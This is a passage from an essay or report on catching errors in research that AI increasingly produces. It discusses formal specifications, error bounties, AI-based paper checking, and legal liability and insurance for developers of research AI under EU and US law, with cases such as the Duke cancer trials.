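Specifications are probably most useful in data cleaning. The hip study's specification could require that every patient appears once, either in the final table or in a list of exclusions, and that no value changes except under a named rule. It would also have to classify every discharge code in the hospital's database as "home" or "not home". The statistician could still classify the rehabilitation ward wrongly, but she would have to do so in a list that the physiotherapist could read.

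For the statistical model, a specification can require the program to find the best-fitting coefficients to within a stated tolerance, but whether to include the patients' fitness in the model is a medical question.

Inference is more complicated, because its preconditions often concern the world. A mathematician can prove that a 95% confidence interval will contain the true saving in 95% of repeated studies if the patients are independent of each other and the model is right. A program can check that each patient ID occurs once in a file, but it can't establish that the patients are independent, so a researcher has to assume this and defend it.

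Software can confirm that the figure in the abstract is the one the program returned. But the claim "Walking early gets patients home sooner" is about patients, so no property of the program could make it true.

### Old errors, new proofs

The software errors described earlier give a rough idea of what verification would have caught.

| Error | Would a proof have caught it? | Would ordinary tests have caught it? |
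|---|---|---|
| Swapped pairs in the protein data | Yes | Yes, on a protein with a known structure |
| NMR files matched by position | Yes | Only on an affected operating system |
| Gene names turned into dates | Yes | Yes, by comparing names before and after |
| Five countries missing from a formula | Yes | Yes, by counting the countries |
| Wrong assumptions about noise in brain scans | No, outside the specification | Yes, on scans with no real effect |
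| Term missing from the tritium model | No, if the specification copied the source paper | Yes |
| Growth averaged by country instead of by year | No, outside the specification | No |

Every "yes" in the middle column holds only if somebody wrote the right specification. A proof about the NMR scripts would have needed a description of how an operating system lists files. A programmer who had only used Windows 10 might have written that the two lists always come in the same order, and the faulty scripts would then have passed verification, much as CompCert's proof passed despite the misdescribed chip.

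Ordinary tests would have caught nearly every error that a proof would have caught, and two that a proof would have missed. A research group that uses neither should therefore start with tests. Proofs are most useful for faults that depend on conditions the programmer is unlikely to try.

Formal verification could also help with recalls when AI agents write a new script for every study, as in the example of the 1,000 hospitals. If every script had to come with a proof that it met one shared specification, a correct specification would have kept the rehabilitation-ward mistake out of the 50 scripts that contained it, although a wrong one could have put the mistake into all 1,000. In that case, the field would have to correct only one short document, and a computer could find every script that did not meet the corrected version. This seems worth the risk, provided that enough people read the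 specification before the hospitals use it.

With a sound specification and verified tools, readers would no longer have to trust the statistician to have calculated the number correctly from the data file. Evidence for the rest of the claim would still have to come from careful sampling, audits of the records, and trials or replications with new patients.

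## Error bounties and post-publication review

An error bounty, a payment for finding a mistake in published work, gives people a reason to look for mistakes. Nobody will verify or replicate most published papers, so their mistakes are found only if a reader looks for them, and most readers have little reason to. The student in Hawaiʻi who exposed the faulty NMR scripts was only trying to find out why his numbers disagreed with his colleagues'.

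### ERROR and its price list

The psychologists Malte Elson of the University of Bern and Ruben Arslan of the University of Leipzig launched such a scheme, ERROR (Estimating the Reliability and Robustness of Research), in February 2024. In a letter published in *The ERROR project*, Elson argued that peer review before publication is not enough. He wants influential papers to be reviewed a second time, because their errors can spread through the literature for years.

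According to Dementia Researcher's *Cash for catching scientific errors*, the team prioritizes highly cited papers and asks their authors for permission, partly because only they can supply the data and code. A reviewer then looks for any mistakes, including miscalculations, biased conclusions, and mismatches between what the authors observed and what they reported. A supervisor evaluates the reviewer's report, according to Pesquisa FAPESP.

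Reviewers earn up to 1,000 Swiss francs for each paper they check, plus a bonus that grows with the seriousness of the errors, up to 2,500 francs for those that lead to a major correction or a retraction. An earlier report, Horizons' *Peer Review* (2024), put the rewards for errors at 250 to 2,000 francs and the authors' fee at 250. Authors also receive money if their work proves reliable, according to the University of Zurich's *ERЯOR*. Without that, they would have little to gain from agreeing to a review.

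In *Bug Bounty Program*, Arslan also offers rewards for mistakes in his own papers. A typo earns a beer, and a coding error that changes a number in the paper but no conclusion earns €50. A coding error that changes a conclusion earns €200, or €400 if it is the main conclusion in the abstract.

On this scale, the rehabilitation-ward mistake in the hip study could be worth €50 or €400, depending on whether halving the saving counts as changing the conclusion. Even with a detailed price list, someone with no stake in the payment needs to decide cases like this.

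There are few results so far. The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders* interviewed two early participants, the neuroscientist Jan Wessel and the psychologist Russell Poldrack, who checked one of Wessel's papers and found minor errors. The budget of 250,000 francs over four years would cover 200 papers if each reviewer received the full fee and each paper's authors received 250 francs, or about 67 if every reviewer also earned the largest bonus. As with data sharing, authors who agree to take part are probably more careful than most, so their papers are likely to contain fewer errors than the literature as a whole.

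### What a bounty has to pay

Someone who searches purely for money needs

chance of finding an error × bounty > cost of searching

If a thorough check takes $1,000 worth of labour and has a 10% chance of finding an error that qualifies, a bounty alone has to exceed $10,000 for the reviewer to expect a profit. ERROR's largest bonus is about $2,900, which has an expected value of $290 at these odds. The fee solves this problem by covering her labour whatever she finds, so the bonus only has to give her a reason to look hard.

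The computer scientist Donald Knuth has rewarded readers for finding mistakes since he published the first volume of *The Art of Computer Programming* in 1968. He usually pays $2.56 to the first person who reports an error. By 2001 he had written more than 2,000 cheques, most of which recipients kept as trophies instead of cashing. Such a small reward can work because his readers were already studying the books, so reporting an error took little more than writing a letter. An unknown author could not count on having such attentive readers or on their valuing a cheque for its prestige.

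Some software projects pay people who report security flaws. One that did was curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, counts 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in rewards between April 2019 and January 2026 in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*. Rewards ranged from about $500 for a minor flaw to almost $5,000 for a serious one. One man made 25 of the first 69 paid reports, so a few specialists provided a disproportionate share of the benefit.

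### When searching becomes cheap

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 papers contain a serious error, and that an AI agent can check each paper for $5. The agent finds 80 of the errors but also raises false alarms on 180 of the 900 sound papers. Each check has an 8% chance of finding an error, so checking is profitable if the bounty is above $62.50. At $500 per error, someone who checks all 1,000 papers spends $5,000 and collects $40,000.

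The organisers, however, receive 260 reports, of which 180 are wrong, and somebody has to judge them all. At two hours per report and $60 an hour, judging them costs $31,200, nearly as much as the rewards. If ten hunters run the same model, the organisers could receive 2,600 reports of the same 260 alleged errors.

Hunters have no financial reason to hold back doubtful reports if sending one is free. A deposit that they lose when a report is wrong would change that. If q is the probability that the report is right, R is the bounty and D is the deposit, sending it pays only when

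q × R > (1 − q) × D, or q > D ÷ (R + D)

With a $500 bounty and a $50 deposit, a hunter has to be at least 9% sure of her report to break even. Raising that threshold to 50% would require a deposit equal to the bounty, which would keep out many students. Stenberg rejected an entrance fee for curl because international payments and disputes create extra work, and a fee would also deter people with real findings.

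His bounty ended because of false reports. In earlier years more than 15% of reports described real vulnerabilities, but in 2025 fewer than 5% did. Each report occupied three or four people for between half an hour and three hours. If the average was four person-hours per report, the team spent about 27 hours judging reports for every real vulnerability at the old rate and 80 at the new one. Long, polished reports took the most time to disprove.

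Within months the reports improved. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg writes that curl was receiving about twice as many reports as in 2025, almost all written with some help from AI. He says 15–16% described real vulnerabilities, and he expected to publish close to 50 in 2026. Ending the payments may have helped, but AI models were also improving, and developers of many other projects told him they saw the same trend. The improvement was not universal, and in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), volunteers complained about AI-written reports that lacked specifics.

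Correct reports also take work, because somebody has to fix what they describe. The Internet Bug Bounty, which had funded curl's rewards, spent 80% of its payouts on finding flaws and 20% on fixing them. It has stopped taking new submissions. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* quotes HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes, as saying that the balance needs to change. A scientific bounty should probably set aside money from the start for judges and corrections.

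According to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*, Google now prefers short reports with a reproducer, a file or procedure that makes the bug appear. A critic of the hip study could likewise submit the one-line change that lowers the result from 1.5 days to 0.7, and a computer could confirm the effect before anyone read the argument. A person would still have to decide whether the rehabilitation ward counts as home, and many faults in a study's design can't be demonstrated this way.

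In *Moratorium*, Knuth announced that he would not look at error reports sent after 25 November 2026 until he had posted an updated list of known errors for the book concerned. Readers with language models were sending reports faster than he could read them, and most of the recent ones repeated earlier reports. He verifies everything himself because he wants to take personal responsibility for getting it right. This is sign-off as the rules intend it, but it means everyone has to wait for one 88-year-old to do the checking. A public list of reported errors, marked as unconfirmed, would prevent many of the duplicates without requiring him to delegate any judgment.

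### Criticism after publication

Most people who criticise published papers aren't paid for it. Many of them use PubPeer, a website founded in 2012 where anyone can comment on a paper, often under a pseudonym. Commenters are supposed to rely on evidence that others can check, such as two identical images that the paper presents as different experiments. Authors can reply, but the site can't make them.

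Some commenters are data sleuths, who search systematically for faults in other people's work. The microbiologist Elisabeth Bik and two colleagues inspected the images in 20,621 biomedical papers and reported in 2016 that 3.8% contained problematic duplications. Bik has said that she reported roughly 800 papers to journals, which corrected or retracted only about a third of them within five years.

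Software can do some of the searching. Statcheck, a program by Michèle Nuijten and Sacha Epskamp, recomputes the P values in psychology papers. If a paper reports t(38) = 1.80 and P = 0.04, statcheck calculates P = 0.08 and flags the mismatch. The authors may have made a mistake, or they may have run a one-sided test, for which 0.04 is right. In 2016, Nuijten and colleagues found at least one inconsistent P value in about half of the papers they checked. In one paper in eight, the mismatch might have changed whether a result counted as significant.

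That year Chris Hartgerink posted statcheck reports on about 50,000 papers to PubPeer. Some psychologists objected that he had publicly flagged their work before anyone had checked whether the program was right. Others received reports that listed no errors.

Even a well-founded criticism can take years to have an effect. In *How academic journals profit from scientific mistakes* (The Jakarta Post, 2026), a group of researchers describes its dispute over a Nature paper on deforestation for rubber. Their correction appeared almost two years later, after other papers had cited the original 98 times. They also asked another journal to retract a paper on oil palm, arguing that it mistook replanting for lost production. The journal asked for a written rebuttal instead, which was still under review nearly a year later. This is the critics' account, which the papers' authors may dispute.

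Journals can move much faster. In 2020, The Lancet retracted a study of hydroxychloroquine about two weeks after publishing it. More than 100 researchers had publicly questioned the study, which had interrupted COVID-19 trials around the world. Few critics of a paper on oil palm can expect that much support.

Critics also risk lawsuits. In 2021 Uri Simonsohn, Leif Nelson and Joseph Simmons, who write the blog Data Colada, told Harvard they had concerns about data in papers by Francesca Gino, a professor there. They published their evidence in 2023. Gino, who denies misconduct, sued Harvard and the three bloggers for $25 million. A judge dismissed her claims against the bloggers in September 2024, after they had been defendants for a year and supporters had donated more than $300,000 for their defence.

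A bonus of 2,500 francs is poor compensation for the risk of being sued. ERROR largely avoids this risk by reviewing papers only with their authors' consent, but this also excludes papers by the authors most likely to sue. A bounty program that reviewed papers without consent would need to pay its reviewers' legal costs.

### AI systems that check published papers

The Black Spatula Project takes its name from a 2024 paper on flame retardants in black plastic kitchen utensils. The paper gave 7,000 times 60 as 42,000 instead of 420,000, so people's estimated exposure seemed to be about 80% of a safety limit when it was about 8%. A language model could spot the mistake, so volunteers began running such models on other papers.

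Nature reported in March 2025 that the project had checked about 500 papers and was contacting the authors privately. Joaquin Gulloso, an independent AI researcher who helps coordinate it, estimated that about 10% of its alarms were false. A second project, YesNoError, had checked about 37,000 papers and was posting its findings on a public website. Nick Brown, an experienced sleuth, reviewed 40 of the papers YesNoError had flagged and found false alarms in 14.

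Federico Bianchi and colleagues provided better evidence of precision (the share of reported errors that are real) in *To Err Is Human* (2025). They used GPT-5 to search papers from leading AI conferences for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculated tables. Human experts checked 316 of the reported mistakes and confirmed 263, or 83%. The system reported an average of 5.9 mistakes per paper at NeurIPS 2025, one of the largest of these conferences.

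Most of the mistakes were minor. If the average holds across the roughly 5,300 papers in the main programme, the system would report about 31,000 mistakes, of which 26,000 would be real. Checking all the reports at 15 minutes each would take 7,800 hours, nearly four years of one person's work. Few readers would benefit much from most of that work, so a bounty for any objective mistake, however minor, would not be worthwhile.

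Serious errors have been much harder for AI to find. In 2025, Guijin Son and colleagues tested models on 83 papers containing 91 errors that had led to corrections or retractions. The best model found 21% of them, and only 6% of the errors it reported were among the 91, although some of the others may have been real. Today's models are considerably better, but anyone using them for bounties should ask what share of the serious errors they report are real.

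A more recent audit of biology papers, *Gemini Scientific Peer Reviews*, used Google's Gemini 4 Argon and hid the titles, authors and journals from the model. The project reports a calibration score of 0.969, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, and very similar marks when the model reviewed a paper again. Neither figure measures what share of the model's criticisms experts confirmed, and a model can repeat a wrong verdict consistently. The audit covers only the main text, so the model may criticize a paper for omitting a detail that is in its supplement. Authors can request adjudication, which again takes somebody's time.

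### A shared record of checks

The results of this checking end up in PubPeer threads, bounty reports, blogs and private notes. *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* (Zong and Zhang, 2026) proposes collecting them in a shared system. Each check would refer to one claim in one version of a paper. The checker would record what she examined, the evidence, her confidence, any conflicts of interest and her use of AI. A consortium would verify her identity privately, but she could publish under a pseudonym, which would give her some of the protection that PubPeer offers.

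The system would also record how deep each check went, on a scale from 0 to 7. For the hip study, the levels might look like this:

| Level | Example | What it would reveal about the 1.5 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Relevance note | "Useful for hospital managers" | Nothing |
| 1. Comprehension | A summary of the claims and assumptions | Nothing |
| 2. Claim check | Comparing the abstract with the results table | The numbers agree |
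| 3. Technical audit | Reading the analysis code | The code treats the rehabilitation ward as home |
| 4. Artifact execution | Running the supplied code | The code returns 1.5 days |
| 5. Reproduction | Recreating the analysis from the same data | The result is again 1.5 days |
| 6. Independent replication | Studying new patients | The saving is smaller or absent |
| 7. Downstream validation | A hospital gets patients walking earlier | Stays shorten less than the manager hoped |

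A higher level does not always mean a more rigorous test. The audit at level 3 exposes the mistake, while levels 4 and 5 repeat it. Robustness has no level of its own, although the second statistician's reasonable alternative analysis reduced the saving to 0.3 days. Readers would therefore have to look at what each checker did, not just at the highest level.

Zong and Zhang would have contributors record their judgment before seeing anyone else's. They cite experiments in other settings in which seeing others' opinions changed people's assessments without making them more accurate. They would also make checks citable, so that a researcher could get credit for an afternoon spent checking someone else's code.

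To direct people to the most useful work, Zong and Zhang suggest a score:

priority ∝ fit × uncertainty × value × neglectedness × independence × marginal gain ÷ expected cost

Fit is how competent the checker is at the task. Value is how much depends on the claim being right, and neglectedness is how little anyone has checked it. Independence is lower if the checker shares a laboratory, code or an AI model with the authors or earlier checkers. Marginal gain is how much a check of this depth would add.

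When one statistician is deciding what to do about one claim, only the terms for information gain and time differ between the options. Suppose another summary of the hip study would add 1 unit of information in half an hour, a rerun would add 10 units in eight hours, and a code audit would add 40 units in ten hours. The system would suggest the audit because it adds 4 units per hour, compared with 2 for the summary and 1.25 for the rerun.

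Choosing between papers is harder because someone has to estimate every term in the score. Readers had no reason to doubt the hip study, so they might have put its uncertainty near zero. Because the terms are multiplied, the study would then have scored low, and the statistician would have checked a different paper. Zong and Zhang call the score a starting point for pilots to test. Assigning some checks at random would help find errors in papers that look sound.

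Zong and Zhang also recognise that people could flood the system with plausible papers that gain respectability just by being listed. They would let such papers in but label them "no qualified evaluation recorded", and reserve experts' attention for those that pass a basic screen. People could also flood the system with AI-written checks, especially if checks earn credit. Credit would have to depend on the quality of the evidence, and judging that quality requires the same scarce experts.

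### Blueprints

A single claim is easier to check if the paper makes clear what its claims are. *Toward an Engineering of Science* (Ma, 2026) points out that ordinary prose obscures how claims depend on evidence and on each other, so every reviewer has to work out the structure again. It proposes that authors record this structure once, in a "blueprint" that accompanies the paper. The idea comes from Lean users, who divide long proofs into small lemmas so that many people can work on them separately.

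A blueprint is a graph. Its nodes can be claims, evidence, assumptions, definitions, open questions, risks, or syntheses that combine several premises. Arrows show that one node supports, expands, contradicts, addresses or merely relates to another. Part of the hip study's blueprint might read:

- Claim: patients who walk on the day of the operation go home 1.5 days sooner. Status: supported.
- Evidence for the claim: average stays of 3.1 and 4.6 days. Status: cited.
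- Assumption behind the claim: early and late walkers were equally fit. Status: given.
- Definition: "going home" means leaving the surgical ward. Status: stated.
- Risk, added by a reviewer: some patients moved to the rehabilitation ward. Status: noted.

The physiotherapist might well have noticed the mistake in that definition, though she could not have found it in the code. The surgeon can respond to the risk by adding evidence, revising the argument, or moving the claim from "supported" back to "stated". "Supported" means only that the author considers the matter settled, because no kernel can confirm a claim outside mathematics.

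Software checks the graph against about a dozen rules and issues warnings. It flags circular arguments and claims that are marked as supported but have nothing supporting them. It can't detect a wrong definition or an important missing assumption.

Blueprints save time only if enough people use them. If an author spends ten hours on one and each careful reader saves half an hour, it saves time overall only after 20 careful readers, and many papers may never have that many. Ma has built a prototype but calls the benefit a hypothesis. He suggests comparing how many errors reviewers find in ordinary papers and in blueprints. That would be a good test, and it should include blueprints that AI wrote after the paper was finished, since a pipeline could produce a tidy graph as easily as tidy prose.

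### When no author will answer

Both proposals would keep a valid criticism on record, but neither specifies who must act on it if the author doesn't. The ICMJE's rule relies on authors to make sure somebody investigates questions about their paper. If a pipeline wrote the paper and its operator has moved on, the risk in the blueprint could stay "noted" without anyone acting on it.

Software projects have a clearer custom. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, Stenberg advises them to take responsibility for every security problem, whoever reports it. For the first 477 reports to curl's bounty, the median time to a first response was under an hour, and the team typically took 36 hours to confirm that a problem was real. The maintainers could act because they control the current version of the program. Nobody maintains a published article in that way, but the journal controls the official copy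 and can attach a notice to it.

So the journal should have to respond when the author won't. It could give the author or the pipeline's operator 60 days to answer any criticism that comes with checkable evidence. If neither did, it would label the claim as disputed and unanswered, and pay an independent expert to assess the criticism. If the expert upheld it, the journal would correct the paper, even without the author's consent. A repository like arXiv has no editors to manage this process, but it could at least attach the label.

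Someone has to do the work of answering a paper's critics. A journal could collect the money for this when it accepts the paper, while the operator is still there to pay. It should charge more for a paper that no person is prepared to explain, because the journal is much more likely to have to answer that paper's critics itself.

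## Liability and insurance for developers of research AI

A correction helps a paper's future readers, but people who have already acted on the wrong result may need compensation. An author's signature is less useful for securing compensation than for any of its other purposes. Liability law determines who must pay for a loss, and insurance replaces the small risk of a ruinous payment with regular, predictable premiums. Both could also give AI developers a financial reason to prevent errors in research.

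### From a wrong table to an injured patient

Suppose a university laboratory pays for an AI agent to analyse a small study of a drug. Volunteers took a placebo or 10, 20, 40 or 80 mg a day, and liver damage became common at 40 mg. The agent puts the results one row too low in its table, so each dose gets the results of the next lower dose, and 40 mg looks as safe as 20 mg really is.

The laboratory publishes the table. A drug company that already sells the drug for another disease skips its own dose-finding study and gives 40 mg to 200 patients in a trial. It expects two of them to develop liver damage, but 20 do, and it abandons the trial after spending $6 million. If each injury costs $500,000 in treatment, lost income and suffering, the 18 extra injuries cost $9 million.

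| Who sues | Whom | For what | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Developer | Wasted work and a retraction | The contract probably limits the developer's liability |
| Company | Laboratory or developer | The $6 million trial | It is pure economic loss |
| Patients | Company | Liver damage | Fewest, because the company chose the dose |
| Patients | Laboratory | Liver damage | Whether the laboratory owed strangers a duty of care |
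| Patients | Developer | Liver damage | Whether the agent was a defective product, and whether it caused the harm |

Injured patients would probably seek compensation from the company running the trial first. EU countries must ensure that trials have insurance or a similar guarantee for injured participants, while US federal rules only require researchers to tell participants whether compensation is available. The company may therefore end up paying for an error that began in the developer's software. If it can't recover any of that money from the developer, the developer has little financial reason to fix the software.

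### How much care is enough

In most claims between strangers, the claimant has to prove negligence. This means that the defendant owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused her loss. The American judge Learned Hand proposed a test of reasonable care in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. A precaution is due when

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident it would prevent, and L is the loss if the accident happens.

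Suppose a statistician would charge $3,000 to check the agent's table against the raw data. One in 100 of the agent's analyses contains an error like this one, and one in 1,000 of the faulty papers leads to a trial that injures people. For the laboratory, P was 1 in 100,000 and P × L was $90, so it was not negligent to skip the check. The company knew that 200 people were about to take the drug, so its P was 1 in 100 and its P × L was $90,000. It should have paid the statistician.

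The developer sells 100,000 such analyses a year and can expect them to cause one disastrous trial. If it could halve the error rate for $2 million a year, it would prevent $4.5 million of harm on average, so failing to do so would be negligent.

Courts rarely do this arithmetic, and nobody knows the probabilities this precisely. But under the formula, cheaper checking can change what the law requires. If another AI system could catch 80% of these errors for $5, it would prevent $72 of expected harm per analysis, and the laboratory would have no good excuse for skipping this check. A court might still decide that the laboratory owed no duty to the patients of a company it had never dealt with.

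### A chart and a mushroom book

Under strict product liability, a manufacturer has to pay if a defect in its product injured someone, however careful the manufacturer was. The patients would have to persuade a court that the agent is a product and that its wrong table is a defect. Two American decisions suggest how that argument might go.

In 1964 an airliner crashed on its approach to Las Vegas, killing everyone on board. The pilots were using a chart made by Jeppesen. Its figures were correct, but its two drawings of the approach, one from above and one from the side, seemed to have the same scale, although one covered 15 miles and the other three. In *Aetna Casualty & Surety v. Jeppesen* (1981), a federal appeals court treated the chart as a defective product.

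Ten years later the same court decided *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*. Two people had eaten wild mushrooms after consulting a mushroom encyclopedia, and both needed liver transplants. The court held that strict liability does not cover the ideas in a book, and that the publisher had no duty to check them. It compared a chart to a compass, and the encyclopedia to a book about how to use one. It also suggested that software that fails to produce its intended result might count as a product.

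The EU's Court of Justice made a similar distinction in 2021. An Austrian newspaper had mistakenly advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a skin reaction, but the court held that the newspaper was not a defective product.

An agent that calculates a table from a laboratory's data seems closer to the chart, because people use it as an instrument and rely on its numbers without reading an argument for them. An agent that reviews the literature and recommends a dose is closer to the book. American judges are beginning to draw this distinction within a single piece of software. In 2025 a judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI over a teenager's death to proceed where they concerned the app's design, but not the ideas it expressed.

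The laboratory's published paper is much more like the encyclopedia. Strict liability could therefore apply to the developer but not to the laboratory or the journal, even though all three helped the wrong table reach the company.

### The company's six million dollars

The company, like the hospital that hired physiotherapists because of the hip study, has suffered pure economic loss, which American and English courts usually refuse to compensate in negligence. In 1931 the American judge Benjamin Cardozo refused to hold accountants liable to a lender who had relied on their careless audit. He feared liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class."

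A scientific paper fits this description even better than an audit does, since anyone in the world can rely on a paper for decades. Courts make exceptions when someone supplies information to guide a particular person or a small known group. The company might have had a claim if it had commissioned the laboratory's study, although it would then also have had a contract. French law has no general bar on claims for pure economic loss, but the company would still have to prove fault and causation.

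The rule protects researchers from claims they could never pay, but it also gives developers too little reason to prevent errors. In the example, one bad table costs $15 million in all. A fix that halved the error rate for $5 million a year would save $7.5 million, so it would be worth making. But the developer can be liable only for the patients' $9 million, so the fix would cut its expected liability by at most $4.5 million, which is less than the fix costs.

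### The revised Product Liability Directive

The EU has extended strict liability to software. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products that reach the EU market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, software is a product whether it runs on a laptop or in the cloud, and the developer of an AI system is its manufacturer. According to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), the old and new regimes will run side by side for a time. A substantial modification brings an older product under the new rules, and an AI agent could undergo one quickly.

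However, under the directive, information is not a product. In the example, the agent is software and its table is information. A court could accept the patients' claim because faulty software produced the table, or reject it because they were injured by false information that a company chose to act on. The directive's examples of information are media files, e-books and bare source code. None of these is computed from a customer's data, so the patients seem to have the better argument.

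If the court accepts that the agent is a product, the directive makes the claim much easier to prove:

1. The patients present enough evidence to make their claim plausible. The court then orders the developer to disclose relevant evidence, which can include documents it has to compile for the purpose. If it refuses, the court presumes that the agent was defective.
2. If the technology still makes proof excessively difficult, the patients only have to show that a defect, or its link to their injuries, is likely. They do not have to explain how the AI system works.
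3. The developer can rebut these presumptions. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence for some kinds of product.

The developer can't reduce what it owes the patients by blaming the laboratory for failing to check the table. A warning to check every output would not make an otherwise defective agent safe, and no contract can exclude liability to an injured person. A manufacturer also remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour.

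The directive is much narrower in the kinds of loss it covers. Only people can claim, not companies or universities. They can recover for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, and loss of data that they do not use for work. The directive explicitly excludes pure economic loss. The company could not claim for its trial, nor could the laboratory if the agent corrupted its dataset.

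Logs like those described earlier would be the best evidence of whether the agent or a person misplaced the rows. A product without a legally required logging function is presumed defective. But the EU's AI Act, which imposes logging duties on high-risk systems, exempts AI developed solely for scientific research. Because the error happened in research, the patients may not benefit from this presumption.

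Another exemption covers free, open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A university group could give away a faulty agent without liability under the directive, but a company that built it into a commercial product would be liable. A business that substantially changes someone else's software can also become its manufacturer. Computer Weekly's *Produkthaftung und KI* suggests that training an AI system on one's own data could count as a substantial change.

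### National versions

Member states have to write the directive into their own law. Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* found that by June 2026 only Hungary had done so, while ten other countries had published drafts. The drafts differed in some ways, although the directive is meant to produce the same level of protection in every member state.

Germany published its new Product Liability Act on 27 October. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) explains that German courts will be able to order disclosure from third parties as well as the defendant. Patients who sued only the developer could therefore ask for the laboratory's copy of the agent's log. A third party can refuse to reveal trade secrets, and if it does not disclose evidence, the court does not presume that the product was defective.

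This power may face a legal challenge. The Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026) reports that, at a hearing in April, Gerhard Wagner of Humboldt University doubted whether a national parliament was entitled to add it.

Britain is further behind. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026), the Law Commission opened a consultation in October 2026 on treating software and AI systems as products. The Commission expects to report in late 2027, and the government would then decide whether to legislate.

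### Proposals, bills and disclaimers

National law still governs negligence claims. EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* describes a separate AI Liability Directive, proposed by the European Commission in 2022, that would have set common rules for these claims on disclosure and the burden of proof. It would have made a developer's carelessness easier to prove, but would not itself have made pure economic loss recoverable. The Commission withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025. *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026) connects the withdrawal with a wider concern about over-regulation.

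Some members of the European Parliament want to revive EU rules on AI liability. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialists and Greens called for a new law in October. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. That Act lets regulators fine companies but does not provide compensation for patients. Sam Altman of OpenAI has also suggested a liability framework, but it would apply to companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own and would not cover a wrong dose.

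Two bills introduced in the US Senate in 2025 take opposite approaches. The AI LEAD Act would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court. The RISE Act would protect developers from many claims when a professional, such as a doctor, uses their tool with a client, but only if the developers publish information about how the model works and where it fails. That condition would encourage disclosure, but the protection would leave professionals to bear losses from faults they might not detect even after reading the documentation carefully. A narrower California law, in force since January 2026, prevents defendants who developed or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the system acted autonomously.

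Contracts leave many losses with the customer. OpenAI's 2024 terms for individual users supplied its services "as is" and capped its liability at the greater of $100 or the past year's fees. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves its AI agent's losses with the client. The revised EU directive would not change that, because it covers harm to people, not lost money.

Such terms would probably prevent the laboratory from recovering much from the developer. They would not bind the patients, who never agreed to them.

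### The Duke cancer trials

Patients have already sued over a flawed published analysis. In 2006 and 2007 Anil Potti and Joseph Nevins of Duke University reported that gene activity in a tumour could predict which chemotherapy would work. Duke used their predictors to assign treatment in three trials, which enrolled 117 patients.

Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes, statisticians at MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, could not reproduce the results. According to the *Duke Scandal Timeline*, they began writing to Potti's group in November 2006, before any of the trials started. They later explained the problems in *Deriving chemosensitivity from cell lines* (2010). Some were as simple as the agent's mistake in the dose example. Lists of genes were off by one row, and the labels for sensitive and resistant samples were swapped.

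A warning also came from inside the laboratory in spring 2008, when Bradford Perez, a medical student working for Potti, wrote a detailed critique and took his name off four papers. Gunsalus (2015), in *Misconduct Expert Dissects Duke Scandal*, recounts that Duke's administrators sent Perez to Nevins, who promised to review the data but did not. When Nevins did look in 2010, he found clear signs of manipulation in less than an hour.

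ABC News' *Duke Sued Over Cancer Trials* (2011) reports that Duke halted the trials in 2009, when other researchers could not replicate the work, and resumed them after an internal investigation. In July 2010 a trade newsletter revealed that Potti had falsely claimed to be a Rhodes Scholar. Duke stopped the trials for good that year, Potti resigned, and journals retracted the papers.

*Duke University settles lawsuits alleging that patients were harmed in chemotherapy trials* (Dyer, 2015) reports that patients and the estates of deceased patients filed eight lawsuits. Duke's lawyers planned to argue that nobody had been harmed. Most of the patients had advanced cancer, and the predictors had only assigned them to existing treatments, so the plaintiffs could not show that other care would have extended the patients' lives.

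The family of Juliet Jacobs, who had metastatic lung cancer, replied that length of life was the wrong test. According to The Cancer Letter's report on the lawsuit, they said the trial had led her to accept a second biopsy and harsher chemotherapy than she would otherwise have chosen. Duke settled in May 2015 before a jury could decide, and Duke Chronicle (2015) reported that the terms were confidential, so other patients cannot learn what such an injury is worth or whether a court would have recognised it.

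Six months later the US Office of Research Integrity announced findings of misconduct against Potti. The Cancer Letter's *ORI's Deal with Potti Doesn't Address The Role Duke Deans Played* (2015) reproduces the notice. Potti had stated in one grant application that six of 33 patients responded to a drug, but only four had enrolled and none had responded. He neither admitted nor denied the findings, and agreed to five years of supervision if he returned to federally funded research. The agency took no action against Duke.

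The lawsuits exposed some facts that Duke's own review had not. One filing cited a 2008 email in which a co-author wondered whether one of the predictors was real. But the patients sued in 2011, after the trials had ended, so fear of liability had evidently not been enough to make Duke take the earlier warnings seriously.

The plaintiffs in the Duke case also had a more obvious defendant than the patients in the dose example would have, because Duke employed the researchers, ran the trials and provided the treatment. In automated research, the developer, the laboratory and the company could each blame the other two.

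Causation can be hard to prove even when a patient's injury is obvious. Of the 20 patients with liver damage in the example, two would have been expected to develop it anyway, so there is a 90% chance that the wrong dose injured any one of them. If 12 had been expected to develop it anyway, the chance would fall to 40%. The usual test requires a cause to be more likely than not, so none of the patients would recover damages, and those responsible would pay nothing even though the error had injured eight people.

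### What an insurer would charge

An insurer that covered the developer would start from a simple sum:

premium = expected loss + loading

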